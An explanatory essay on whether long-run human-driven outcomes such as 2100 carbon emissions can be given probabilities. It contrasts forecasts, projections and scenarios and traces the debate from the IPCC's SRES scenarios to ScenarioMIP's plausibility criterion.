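# Scenarios or probabilities: can the long-run future of human-driven systems be forecast?

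## What separates a forecast, a projection and a scenario?

Long-run forecasting of human-driven systems tries to predict, decades ahead, how large a population or an economy will be, how much energy people will use, or how much greenhouse gas they will emit. These quantities depend on human decisions, such as how many children people have, what they buy, whom they elect and which power stations they build. Researchers disagree on whether anyone can attach meaningful probabilities to such outcomes fifty or eighty years ahead. Some publish probability distributions for 2100, while others write scenarios, which are coherent accounts of how the future might unfold, and deliberately omit probabilities.

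Scenario writing developed after the Second World War. As Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte recount in *Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research* (2017), Herman Kahn, at the American research institute RAND, described the future in stories written as if by people living in it, and adopted the word "scenarios" for them. In France, Gaston Berger devised a parallel method, whose scenarios described futures for public policy to aim at. Shell and other large companies took up scenario planning in the 1960s. In climate research, Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues mention in *The Scenario Culture* (2019) a 1988 study that used three emissions scenarios, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, produced its first set of six in 1992.

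Climate research is also where the disagreement is easiest to see. The IPCC gives likelihoods for how the physical climate will respond to greenhouse gases, but mostly declines to give them for how the societies that emit those gases will develop.

### Four ways to talk about world emissions in 2100

People use "forecast", "projection" and "scenario" inconsistently. Spangenberg (2015), in *System Complexity, Scenario Analysis and Indicators*, complains that people now label predictions, projections and probabilistic forecasts as scenarios, and present some scenarios, such as those for economic growth, as predictions. Yet Spangenberg also uses "forecasting" to mean exploring possible futures, which is nearly the opposite of what a weather forecaster means by it. A single quantity, the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2100, is enough to show how the terms differ.

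A **forecast** is a statement of what will happen, or of how likely each outcome is, all things considered. To use invented numbers, a forecaster might give a 90% chance that world emissions in 2100 will be between 5 and 50 billion tonnes. The forecaster has to allow for elections, wars, inventions and carbon taxes. If emissions reach 70 billion tonnes because governments abandoned their climate policies, that doesn't excuse the error, because the forecaster had to consider how likely governments were to abandon them.

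A **projection** states what would happen given certain inputs: "If every government kept its 2025 policies unchanged, the world would emit about 40 billion tonnes in 2100." A change of policy does not refute it. The IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Annex I*, the glossary to part of its sixth assessment, says that projections, unlike predictions, depend on assumptions "that may or may not be realised". *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (2010) calls the same idea "model implications". Emissions can also be the input of a projection, with temperature as the output. CPUC's *reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*, which reproduces IPCC definitions for a Californian regulator, distinguishes climate predictions from climate projections. A prediction is an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve from its present state, while a projection is the simulated response to a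 scenario of future emissions or concentrations.

Economists often call a projection a conditional forecast. *Taking the Highway or the Green Road?* (2025), for instance, presents both conditional and unconditional temperature forecasts. Its adverse case keeps carbon dioxide between two published scenarios, at roughly 446 to 490 parts per million in 2038, and assumes that methane and nitrous oxide follow the higher scenario exactly. Any probability range for the resulting temperatures holds only under those conditions.

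An **exploratory scenario** is an internally consistent account of one possible future, given without a probability. The IPCC's glossary describes scenarios as neither predictions nor forecasts. Consistency is the hard part. Wheatcroft and colleagues give the example of a green-minded party that might win an election and would then both raise taxes on emissions and increase subsidies for renewable energy. A scenario in which the party wins must include both changes because they share a cause.

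The current climate scenarios come from ScenarioMIP, the international project that chooses which scenarios climate models run. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe seven. In the High scenario, governments roll back climate policies and the rapid expansion of renewable energy slows substantially. Across the seven, world emissions in 2100 range from about a third above today's level to a net removal of some 10 to 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

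All seven have to be "plausible", and the meaning of that word has become stricter. Rosenbaum, Benini and Ciuffo (2012), in *Development of Sustainability Scenarios*, took it to mean only that a scenario does not contradict current knowledge about nature and society. Van Vuuren and colleagues require a non-negligible likelihood, and acknowledge that this is a subjective judgment. So even a scenario without a stated probability now has a rough lower limit on its likelihood, because somebody has judged it likely enough to consider.

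A **normative scenario** starts from a target and works backwards to the steps that would reach it. ScenarioMIP's Very Low scenario has this character. Its designers aimed to limit warming to 1.5 °C at the end of the century, with as little overshoot as they judged feasible, and the emissions for 2100 follow from that aim. Writing such a scenario does not mean predicting that governments will pursue it. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by the question a user wants answered: what will happen, what can happen, or how someone can reach a given target. They count forecasts as scenarios too, because many practitioners do, though they concede that Kahn would have rejected the usage.

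A complete emissions path does not determine how much the climate will warm. ScenarioMIP's new High scenario has lower emissions than its predecessor, but warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 because the climate's response to a given amount of emissions is uncertain, according to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from IAMC, the consortium of modelling teams that build such scenarios. Projections based on a scenario can therefore include probabilities for different amounts of warming, even if the scenario has not been assigned a probability.

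### Probability, risk and uncertainty

"A 90% chance" has two common readings. On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens over a long run of similar cases. An insurer who knows that one house in a thousand burns down each year is using frequencies. For the year 2100, there are no comparable centuries to count. On the subjective reading, a probability is a degree of belief. A person who gives an event a probability of 0.3 regards 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event occurs. This reading allows probabilities for one-off events, but two sensible people with the same evidence can hold different ones.

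Published probabilities for 2100 usually mix frequencies with degrees of belief. A statistician counts how often growth rates or birth rates moved by a given amount in the past, and then judges that the past is a fair guide to the next eighty years.

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for chances that people can calculate, as with dice, or estimate from statistics. A champagne maker does not know which bottles will burst, but knows about how many will, and can treat the loss as a regular cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with similar cases and count the outcomes. A businessman deciding whether to open a new kind of factory has an opinion about whether it will succeed, and perhaps about how reliable that opinion is, but he has no statistics on similar factories.

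John Maynard Keynes reached a related position from the theory of probability. In *A Treatise on Probability*, also published in 1921, he argued that some probabilities have no numerical value and that people cannot always rank two of them. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, for example, it may be impossible to say whether rain is more likely than not. In 1937 Keynes applied this idea to economics. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead, which he considered uncertain in a sense that roulette was not.

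Guivarch and colleagues define **deep uncertainty** as a situation in which analysts do not know, or decision makers cannot agree on, the models that relate the main forces, the probability distributions of the main variables, or the value of the outcomes. Any one of these gaps is enough to make uncertainty deep, and emissions in 2100 arguably involve all three. For example, Mercure, Pollitt and colleagues (2015) point out in *Modelling complex systems of heterogeneous agents to better design sustainability transitions policy* that models which assume a fully employed economy in equilibrium rule out any economic gain from climate policy, while models without that assumption allow a gain or a loss. There is also no agreed probability distribution for economic growth over eighty years, and no agreed way to weigh costs today against damage to people not yet born.

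The newer term, deep uncertainty, adds disagreement to Knight's idea. Ten experts may each be confident in a precise probability of high emissions in 2100, but if their numbers range from 2% to 40%, the people who must act on them still face deep uncertainty.

### Checking a stated probability

A single probability is hard to prove wrong. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecaster can reply that outcomes with a 30% chance do sometimes happen. Probabilities need to be checked across many forecasts together.

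**Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% should occur. Similarly, about 90% of a forecaster's 90% prediction intervals should contain the true value. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Someone who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day will be well calibrated, but their forecasts won't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A good forecast also needs **sharpness**, which means probabilities close to 0 or 1, or narrow ranges. A forecaster should be as sharp as possible without losing calibration.

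The **Brier score**, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both qualities. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p*, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Suppose that someone forecasts, in four successive years, whether world emissions will rise:

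| Year | Stated probability of a rise | Did emissions rise? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.7 | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.6 | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.2 | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The squares add up to 0.50, and dividing by four gives a score of 0.125. Another forecaster who said 50% every year would have been perfectly calibrated, since emissions rose in two of the four years, but would have scored a worse 0.25 because those forecasts lacked sharpness. Four forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster.

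Squaring the error also gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the true chance is *q* but announces *p*, the forecaster should expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*, so announcing a higher or lower probability makes the expected score worse.

None of this applies to a single scenario, because its writers supply no *p* to put into the formula. If emissions in 2100 are half of today's, the High scenario will look nothing like the world, but its designers will have made no error that a score could measure. Rosenbaum and colleagues say that events can falsify a forecast but not a scenario, with one exception. If all the assumptions of a scenario came true exactly and the outcome still differed, the causal reasoning behind it must have been faulty. This would test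 the projection inside the scenario, but over eighty years the assumptions will hardly ever come true exactly.

Wheatcroft and colleagues observe that a scenario usually specifies a path, such as an electricity price for every year, and that reality will almost certainly not follow that path exactly. To attach a useful probability to an existing scenario, analysts have to widen the path into a band, such as "emissions in 2100 above today's level". The bands together have to cover every possibility. If they do not, Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest reserving some probability for a scenario called "something else".

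Scenarios published without numerical probabilities still involve judgments about likelihood. In 2014 a manager at National Grid, which publishes energy scenarios for Britain, said that the company assigned no probabilities to them and liked to think of each as equally plausible. Wheatcroft and colleagues reply that this arguably endorses treating them as equally likely. They also note that analysts who omit a scenario because it seems unlikely have already judged its probability.

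### Weighting the scenarios

A standard identity, the law of total probability, joins scenarios to forecasts:

P(outcome) = Σ P(outcome given scenario) × P(scenario)

The sum runs over all the scenarios, which must not overlap and must cover every possibility. For example, the scenarios could be high, medium and low bands of emissions, and the outcome could be warming of more than 3 °C by 2100. Climate models might put the chance of passing 3 °C at 0.7 with high emissions, 0.4 with medium and 0.05 with low. These three numbers are projections. To combine them into one forecast, somebody has to assign each band a probability, which serves as its weight.

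With equal weights the answer is (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.05) ÷ 3, or about 0.38. An analyst who thinks high emissions improbable might instead choose weights of 0.05, 0.65 and 0.30:

(0.05 × 0.7) + (0.65 × 0.4) + (0.30 × 0.05) = 0.035 + 0.26 + 0.015 = 0.31

Without choosing weights, an analyst can conclude only that the probability lies between 0.05 and 0.7, a range too wide to be very helpful. The "something else" scenario adds further uncertainty. If the analyst gives it a tenth of the probability and shrinks the other weights in proportion, the other scenarios contribute 0.28. Since nobody knows how warm "something else" would be, the total could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.38.

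The two factors in each product come from different kinds of knowledge. In *Probabilistic scenario analysis*, Van Vuuren and Riahi describe the geophysical part as a well-defined system that obeys physical laws. Because past relationships also hold in the future, they say, researchers can derive formal distributions from the parameter combinations that reproduce the historical record. The socio-economic part depends on how people respond. Both camps accept the identity but disagree over whether anyone can know the weights.

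People who work only with scenarios hold that nobody can estimate how likely each one is, at least not well enough to call the result a probability. Van Vuuren and colleagues do not assign probabilities because, they argue, existing attempts rest on judgments that the research community does not widely share. This position often reflects the view, set out by Rosenbaum and colleagues, that people have yet to decide what 2100 will be like, so forecasters have no fixed fact to discover.

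Those who favour probabilities argue that people planning for 2100 have to judge how likely different futures are, and that it is better to state those judgements openly so others can criticise them. Mercure and colleagues call forecasting "both necessary and inevitable" and see no inherent reason why social scientists could not quantify likelihood as climate scientists do. They do not claim to predict wars, election results or other unique events.

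## Why do climate scenario builders decline to give probabilities?

In the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES, 2000), the IPCC presented 40 scenarios of emissions up to 2100 and explained why it gave no likelihood for any of them. This decision started an argument that still continues, although scenario builders now give different reasons for leaving likelihoods out.

### Forty scenarios without likelihoods

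A 1995 review found the IPCC's earlier scenarios out of date on matters such as sulphur emissions and the income gap between rich and poor countries, and the IPCC commissioned a new set the following year. The writing team first reviewed the scenarios that other researchers had published, then wrote four "storylines", short narratives of how the world might develop.

| Storyline | Population growth | Economy and technology |
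|---|---|---|
| A1 | Low | Very rapid growth; efficient new technologies spread quickly; regional incomes converge |
| A2 | High | Slower and more fragmented growth; regions rely on themselves |
| B1 | Low | Rapid shift towards services and information; clean technologies; global solutions |
| B2 | Moderate | Intermediate growth; local solutions |

Six modelling teams turned the storylines into numbers. In some runs they kept population and economic output within agreed limits, but they chose many other inputs themselves. Two scenarios with the same storyline can therefore differ because of how the models work or how the modellers interpreted the storyline.

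The team's instructions ruled out scenarios with new climate policies, such as those in which countries met the targets of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions. Any probabilities would therefore have been conditional, such as the chance of high emissions if governments took no further action on climate change.

The IPCC team left out probabilities for several reasons, the first being that the future is "inherently unpredictable". The team contrasted well-understood systems, whose future states scientists can predict, with systems so poorly understood that people can grasp them only by intuition and describe them best in images and stories. They thought it "virtually impossible" to predict emissions accurately, because emissions depend on population, economic development and technology, which interact in ways that nobody understands well. They also pointed out that some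 uncertainty comes from factors researchers leave out because they do not know about them, and that nobody can measure this uncertainty.

The second reason was that people would disagree about which storyline was more likely. This is a weaker claim than the first. Someone can still collect probabilities from experts who disagree and publish the spread, but those probabilities are useless if the future is unpredictable in principle.

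Counting how many published scenarios end with high emissions wouldn't give a probability either. Many researchers had used IS92a, one of the 1992 scenarios, as the reference case for their own work, so the IPCC authors warned that such a count would partly measure how often people had reused it.

The team tried to stop readers from treating any one scenario as the most likely. It chose an even number of storylines so that none would look like the middle one, gave them plain labels, and called none of them "business as usual". It also advised users to run at least six of the scenarios, and not to average them into a "best estimate" or combine the population of one with the economy of another.

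The IPCC described all 40 scenarios as "equally valid", which readers could easily take to mean equally likely. But giving them equal weights requires first deciding what to count. The scenarios followed four storylines and originally fell into seven groups. Four of those groups belonged to the A1 storyline and explored different energy technologies. A1 has a probability of 1/4 if the storylines are weighted equally, but 4/7 if the groups are. At a meeting in Kathmandu in March 2000, delegates merged the two A1 groups that relied most on fossil fuels, which left six groups. This was a decision about presentation, but under equal group weights it would have cut the probability of a fossil-fuel-intensive world from 2/7 to 1/6.

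The 40 scenarios also did not cover every possibility. The team excluded "surprises", and it left out "disaster" scenarios because they are difficult to quantify with formal models, not because it thought them improbable. Anyone assigning probabilities to the set would therefore have needed to add a "something else" scenario.

### The exchange in *Nature*

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, thought SRES was wrong to omit probabilities. In guidance for IPCC authors in 2000, he and Richard Moss had argued that experts should estimate probability distributions rather than leave this to users who know less about the subject. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, applied this argument to SRES. Policymakers have to judge how likely dangerous warming is before they can decide how much to spend on preventing it, so they will make up their own probabilities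 if the experts don't provide any.

Schneider showed how much depends on those weights by combining scenarios with different values of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In a later version of the calculation, he used the SRES scenarios A1FI, in which the world relies heavily on fossil fuels, and A1T, in which it moves mostly to other energy sources. For each scenario, he calculated warming with a low, a middle and a high climate sensitivity, using the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of a published probability distribution. He then checked which combinations passed 3.5 °C before 2100.

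Under A1FI, warming passed 3.5 °C with the middle and high climate sensitivities, while under A1T it did so only with the high one. Since the low, middle and high values are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the chance of passing 3.5 °C is between 50% and 90% under A1FI and between 10% and 50% under A1T. If these were the only two possible futures, someone who gave A1FI a weight of 0.9 would get an overall chance between 46% and 86%, while someone who gave it 0.1 would get between 14% and 54%. Both scenarios come from the same storyline and differ mainly in energy technology, so these two people disagree about which power stations and fuels will be used, and climate science can't settle that.

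Within months, other researchers had supplied their own weights. The IPCC had published a range of 1.4 to 5.8 °C for warming between 1990 and 2100 without saying which parts of the range were more likely. Wigley and Raper, in *Interpretation of high projections for global-mean warming* (2001), treated every SRES scenario as equally likely and calculated a 90% interval of 1.7 to 4.9 °C, assuming no policies to limit climate change. The IPCC (2007) described equal weighting as the most controversial assumption in Wigley and Raper's work, and quoted the SRES statement that the scenarios had no probabilities. So Schneider's prediction about users was right, at least for these two, who were experts on climate models.

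Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write SRES, replied to Schneider in *Nature* in July 2001. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, they argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. In the natural sciences, they said, probabilities come from repeated experiments on systems whose laws stay the same. Researchers can't repeat experiments on societies, and the rules by which economies and technologies develop can change within a century.

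This is a good objection to probabilities understood as frequencies, but a weaker one to degrees of belief, and Schneider was asking for expert judgment. Defenders of scenarios object to subjective probabilities too. In their 2014 presentation, van Vuuren and Riahi quote the view that giving them "in a situation of ignorance" dismisses the uncertainty and replaces it with "spuriously constructed expert opinion". On this view, a number such as 20% looks like knowledge even when very little evidence supports it. But declining to give a number doesn't add knowledge, and somebody still has to decide what to build.

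Pittock, Jones and Mitchell sided with Schneider in a letter to *Nature* later in 2001, *Probabilities will help us plan for climate change*, which made the case on behalf of the people who have to decide. A port authority, for example, has almost no influence on world emissions, but it has to choose one height for its sea wall. It can't tell from a list of equally valid futures whether building for the highest one is worth the money. Van Vuuren and Riahi illustrate the same argument with an asteroid that could destroy the Earth. People can't decide how much to worry about it until they know whether the chance is, say, one in a billion.

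### Whether decisions need probabilities

By 2002 some IPCC contributors were trying to move the next assessment towards probability distributions that would represent a scientific consensus. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, argued against relying on such distributions. They questioned whether policymakers need them to choose a policy, an argument that does not depend on it being impossible to assign probabilities to social outcomes.

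The usual method, which Lempert and colleagues call "predict-then-act", starts with probabilities for future states of the world and ranks policies by their expected results. They agree that it often works very well. With climate change, however, many different people face many different decisions under deep uncertainty. Under those conditions, Lempert and colleagues say, probabilities collected from experts may describe the world badly and lead people to prepare for too narrow a range of futures. Politicians may also believe whichever experts' probabilities suit their existing priorities, in which case expert probabilities would not remove the politically motivated guesswork that Schneider worried about.

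Scenario builders accept probabilities for many physical quantities. Researchers can estimate a distribution for climate sensitivity by comparing model results with temperature records since 1856, and one such estimate was much wider than the IPCC's range. Emissions are harder to forecast this way because the forces that drive them influence one another and can change over time. The twentieth century differed from the nineteenth in important ways, and policymakers have good reason to expect the same of the twenty-first.

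Their alternative is to start with a proposed policy, run it through many possible futures, and look for the ones in which it does badly. Analysts consider probabilities only after that, when they ask how likely those bad futures would have to be before another policy became the better choice. In one study of emissions cuts, only the chance of very large climate damage and the chance of a highly variable climate made much difference to the choice of strategy. A policymaker using this method needs to know only whether each of those two probabilities is above or below a certain level.

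Lempert and colleagues concede that their method in many respects involves more subjective judgment than the usual one. Analysts still choose the models, the range of futures and the policies to compare. Schneider could also reply that policymakers must still decide whether the chance of very large damage is above or below the critical level, and that experts should help them do so. The method still requires people to agree on some probabilities, though far fewer than the usual method does.

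Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme concluded in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?* (2004) that whether planners need probabilities depends on the decision. The kind of assessment also matters. In *New assessment methods and the characterisation of future conditions*, Carter, Jones and colleagues (2007) explain that a "top-down" study begins with global scenarios, works out the local climate and then estimates the damage. Any weights assigned to the global scenarios affect every later step. A "bottom-up" study begins with a particular place and how its people cope with the climate they already have, so a town that floods every few years can justify improving its drains without knowing the probability of the A1FI scenario.

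Dessai and Hulme also regarded every probability of future climate change as subjective, conditional and provisional. They thought the hardest problem was that people may change their behaviour in response to the forecast. They still saw promise in combining scenarios with conditional probabilities.

Van Vuuren and Riahi reached a similar position ten years later. They thought probabilities for social scenarios would help in some applications, but could not see how to estimate the chance that governments will adopt strict climate policies. They suggested it would be much easier to assume a policy and then estimate probabilities for everything else. They also presented a 2013 analysis by Rogelj and colleagues that ranked four uncertainties by how much they affect the chance of keeping warming below 2 °C. The timing of political action came first, followed by the response of the climate, energy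 demand, and technology. The ranking is incomplete because the analysis did not separately assess population or economic growth. Still, a probability distribution that assumes a particular policy may be sound but leaves out the largest of the four uncertainties, which van Vuuren and Riahi had no method for estimating.

### The current rule

The designers of the newest climate scenarios still give no probabilities, but their explanation is more modest than the one in SRES. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that recent studies giving probability distributions for emissions can provide valuable insights, but object that the methods rest on judgments "not widely shared across the community". They no longer argue that the future is inherently unpredictable. They describe the likelihood of their scenarios as a research question, which implies that researchers might make progress on it.

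Every scenario does have to be plausible. In a box on terminology, the authors define likelihood as the probability that a chosen event will occur, such as a change within a given range. A plausible scenario needs a "non-negligible likelihood". They set no numerical threshold for this, but call a scenario implausible if its likelihood is too low to be relevant to the project's purposes.

The box also suggests that a plausible outcome should follow from a chain of causes that fits what scientists know about nature and society. For scenarios with strong climate policy, it considers whether people could carry out the policy, given physical, technological, economic, social and institutional limits. This assessment may include comparing the scenario with similar past changes.

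These judgments depend on a major assumption, that climate change does no damage. All the scenarios make it because other researchers will add the damage later, using the results of the climate models. Van Vuuren and colleagues note that the assumption matters most for the high scenarios. They expect the set to produce warming of up to almost 3.5 °C by 2100, and they judged the emissions at the high end plausible in a world where that much warming harms neither economies nor populations. This leaves open whether the same emissions would be plausible in a world that suffered the damage.

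Scientists who commented on the draft posted for open review in January 2025 asked for the missing probabilities. Neither of the two official referees, Jean-François Lamarque and Colin Jones, asked for them. Lamarque questioned the need for a new high scenario, and Jones asked whether recent political events, such as the United States leaving the Paris Agreement, called for more scenarios with medium to high emissions.

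One of them, Nathan Gillett, observed that the draft ignored the literature on probabilistic emissions, which finds medium emissions more likely than the extremes. He wanted the paper to discuss this research and its value for adaptation, but he did not want the project to run hundreds of weighted scenarios, which would take far too much computing time. Detlef van Vuuren first replied that such studies give "conditional probabilities at best", because they reflect the present political situation. In the final version, Van Vuuren and colleagues added a paragraph on the studies and explained why they had not followed them.

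Another commenter in the same review gave van Vuuren's reply some support. Massimo Tavoni wrote in March 2025 that a backlash against climate policy had grown in the year since van Vuuren and colleagues conceived the framework. He proposed a scenario in which emissions stay high until after mid-century and then fall quickly, and they added it. If political events can change a set of scenarios within a year, they could change a set of probabilities just as fast. That is a reason to revise probabilities regularly, as weather forecasters do, and it applies equally to judgments of plausibility. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that views on plausibility change over time, and they now consider the highest emissions in the previous round of scenarios implausible.

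David Huard, whose office helps engineers and planners use climate projections, was more insistent. He had worked on *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* (2022), which estimated relative likelihoods for the two previous generations of scenarios. He wrote that decision makers want to know how likely emissions are to follow a given scenario. Moss and Schneider had asked experts for such estimates twenty-five years earlier, and Huard hoped that scientists would finally attempt them.

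### Is a "non-negligible likelihood" already a probability?

By scenario builders' own definitions, calling a scenario plausible is a claim about probability. If likelihood means the probability of an event, then a plausible scenario is one whose probability is above some minimum. The claim has to refer to a band of outcomes around the scenario, and it is vague because scenario builders state neither the width of the band nor the minimum.

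Van Vuuren and colleagues make a second, less obvious judgment about likelihood. They asked modellers to make the High scenario "as high as plausible" and the Very Low scenario "as low as plausible", so they expect people to consider these two less likely than the scenarios in between. This partly ranks the scenarios by likelihood without giving numbers.

The earlier example, with its 0.7, 0.4 and 0.05 chances of passing 3 °C under high, medium and low emissions, shows how much information each judgment contains. Without weights, the overall chance could be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.7. Suppose that "non-negligible" means at least 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration. If each band must have a weight of at least 0.01, the range hardly changes:

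lowest: (0.01 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 0.4) + (0.98 × 0.05) = 0.06

highest: (0.98 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 0.4) + (0.01 × 0.05) = 0.69

The second judgment is that neither the high band nor the low band is more likely than the medium one. With both judgments, the most pessimistic weights allowed are 0.495 for high, 0.495 for medium and 0.01 for low, which give a chance of about 0.55. Swapping the weights for high and low gives the most optimistic chance, 0.23. The range is now less than half as wide as it was at the start. In this example, a planner learns almost nothing about the chance of passing 3 °C from hearing that all three bands are plausible, but quite a lot from their ranking.

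Neither judgment is easy to check afterwards, because neither includes a number to compare with what happened. The threshold for "non-negligible" also depends on the purpose. A company planning its next ten years may ignore a 2% chance of very high emissions that the designers of a dam would need to take into account. When scenario builders call a scenario plausible, they partly mean that it is worth running climate models on.

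There is still a reasonable case for stopping at plausibility, even though the scenario builders reject published probabilities because they depend on subjective judgments and admit that plausibility is a subjective judgment too. People can agree on a rough judgment more easily than on a precise one. A scientist who gives the High scenario a 3% chance and another who gives it 20% can both accept that it belongs in the set, but they could not both endorse a single figure.

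As a result, users never see the disagreement between 3% and 20%, which could matter a great deal to someone designing a sea wall. The scenario builders could have published the range of their own estimates without agreeing on a figure, but they left that work to others. After Huard's comment, Van Vuuren and colleagues added the relative likelihood of the scenarios to their list of topics for future research.

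## Can climate science's methods for stating likelihood be applied to societies?

Mercure and colleagues believe that social scientists could state likelihoods the way climate scientists do. Climate scientists use more human judgment to arrive at a likelihood than the percentages in IPCC reports might suggest.

### How climate scientists arrive at a likelihood

A climate model calculates how heat, air and water move around the planet. One run gives one possible future, so modellers produce an **ensemble**, a large set of varied runs. They run the same model from slightly different starting conditions to see how much the climate fluctuates by itself. They also vary its parameters, the numbers that stand in for processes too small or too poorly understood to calculate directly, such as cloud formation. Finally, they compare models from different research centres.

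To turn the spread of an ensemble into a likelihood, scientists compare the models with measurements and with evidence of past climates, and a team of experts then decides how far to trust the results. The experts' range may be narrower than the models'. The opening chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical climate, *Framing, Context and Methods* by Chen, Rojas and colleagues, puts climate sensitivity between 2 and 5 °C with 90% probability. The models alone gave a wider range, but other evidence made some of their values look improbable.

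For the warming projections in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2013), by contrast, the experts took the range that contained the middle 90% of model results and gave it a probability of only "at least 66%", to allow for uncertainties that the models did not cover. Lowering the probability of a fixed range has the same effect as widening the distribution. On a bell curve, a 90% range extends 1.64 standard deviations either side of the middle, and a 66% range only 0.95, so the experts were allowing for an uncertainty up to 1.7 times as large as the models showed.

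The wording for such judgments comes from Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, which IPCC authors also followed in the sixth assessment. Each likelihood term has a fixed meaning:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
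| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

Authors may use "about as likely as not" only when they have evidence that the probability is near the middle of the scale, not when they have no idea what it is.

A separate scale describes **confidence**, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn readers not to treat confidence as a probability. For example, someone can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. IPCC authors generally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high.

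Climate scientists are supposed to make less precise claims when they know less. If they can work out a range for a quantity, they should give the range's likelihood where possible. If they know only whether the quantity will rise or fall, they can state their confidence in that direction. If they don't know the direction, they should describe the conditions that would lead to a rise or a fall.

These rules cover all three of the IPCC's working groups, including the one on cutting emissions, which mostly studies human behaviour, so the rules themselves do not prevent anyone from stating a likelihood for a social outcome. Before 2010 the groups used different methods. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017), the physical science group mainly used likelihoods in the fourth assessment, while the group on cutting emissions used a different approach. The guidance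 for that assessment had explained that the natural and social sciences use "quite different" kinds of information and analysis.

Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes complaints that authors applied the common language inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the difference between the scales remains unclear. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* adds that statements of confidence often rest on expert judgment rather than a repeatable process. Climate likelihoods are therefore partly degrees of belief, so rejecting social probabilities merely because they are subjective would mean rejecting many physical ones too. A better objection is that experts on society have less evidence to check their judgment against.

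### Three sources of uncertainty about warming

Chen and colleagues divide the uncertainty in climate projections into three main parts. **Internal variability** is the climate's own fluctuation, which would continue without human emissions. **Model uncertainty** concerns how the climate responds to a given path of emissions, and **scenario uncertainty** concerns which path people will follow.

The relative size of these uncertainties depends on the place and the date. Internal variability matters little for the global average temperature but much more locally. In northern South America, average temperatures for 2081–2100 differ by 1 °C between two runs of the same model with the same emissions. For summer rainfall in East Asia, projections differ so much between models that the choice of scenario often makes comparatively little difference.

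The scenarios in the 2021 report came from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), the generation before the current ScenarioMIP set. Among the five that the IPCC used most, SSP1-1.9 has the lowest emissions and SSP5-8.5 the highest. By mid-century, the slowest-warming run of SSP5-8.5 has still warmed less than the fastest-warming run of SSP1-1.9. By the end of the century, differences between scenarios are the largest source of uncertainty about global temperature.

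The IPCC also generally attaches no probabilities to this part. Chen and colleagues explain that future emissions depend on the choices of societies, whereas uncertainty about the climate's response comes from limits to what scientists understand and can predict. In a presentation on scenarios, the IPCC (2023) went further and said that the likelihood of an individual scenario "cannot be defined". Yet Chen and colleagues also report that researchers consider the likelihood of emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 to be low because of recent developments in the energy sector. These statements seem compatible only if "low" refers to a range of similar outcomes rather than one exact path.

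New and Hulme (2000), in *Representing uncertainty in climate change scenarios*, had already tried to include all three parts in a single calculation. They wanted a probability distribution for the climate of Scotland and eastern England in the 2080s, and built it in steps:

1. They chose one of four early SRES emissions scenarios at random, each with a probability of one quarter.
2. They drew a climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, with values near 3 °C the most probable, and calculated global warming with a simple climate model.
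3. They used one of fourteen simulations from larger models to translate global warming into local changes in temperature and rainfall.
4. They added random variation, based on a 1,400-year simulation without any human influence on the climate.

They repeated this 50,000 times. All the temperature changes stood out clearly from natural variation, but only about half of the winter rainfall changes did.

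New and Hulme regarded future emissions as "unknowable", but not wholly so, because people can still judge some paths less likely than others. They later tried other weights for the scenarios. They also gave the fourteen simulations equal weight. Eight came from one British model, so that model supplied 57% of the local results only because its owners had run it more often. Counting scenarios caused the same problem in SRES.

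### The case for forecasting society in the same way

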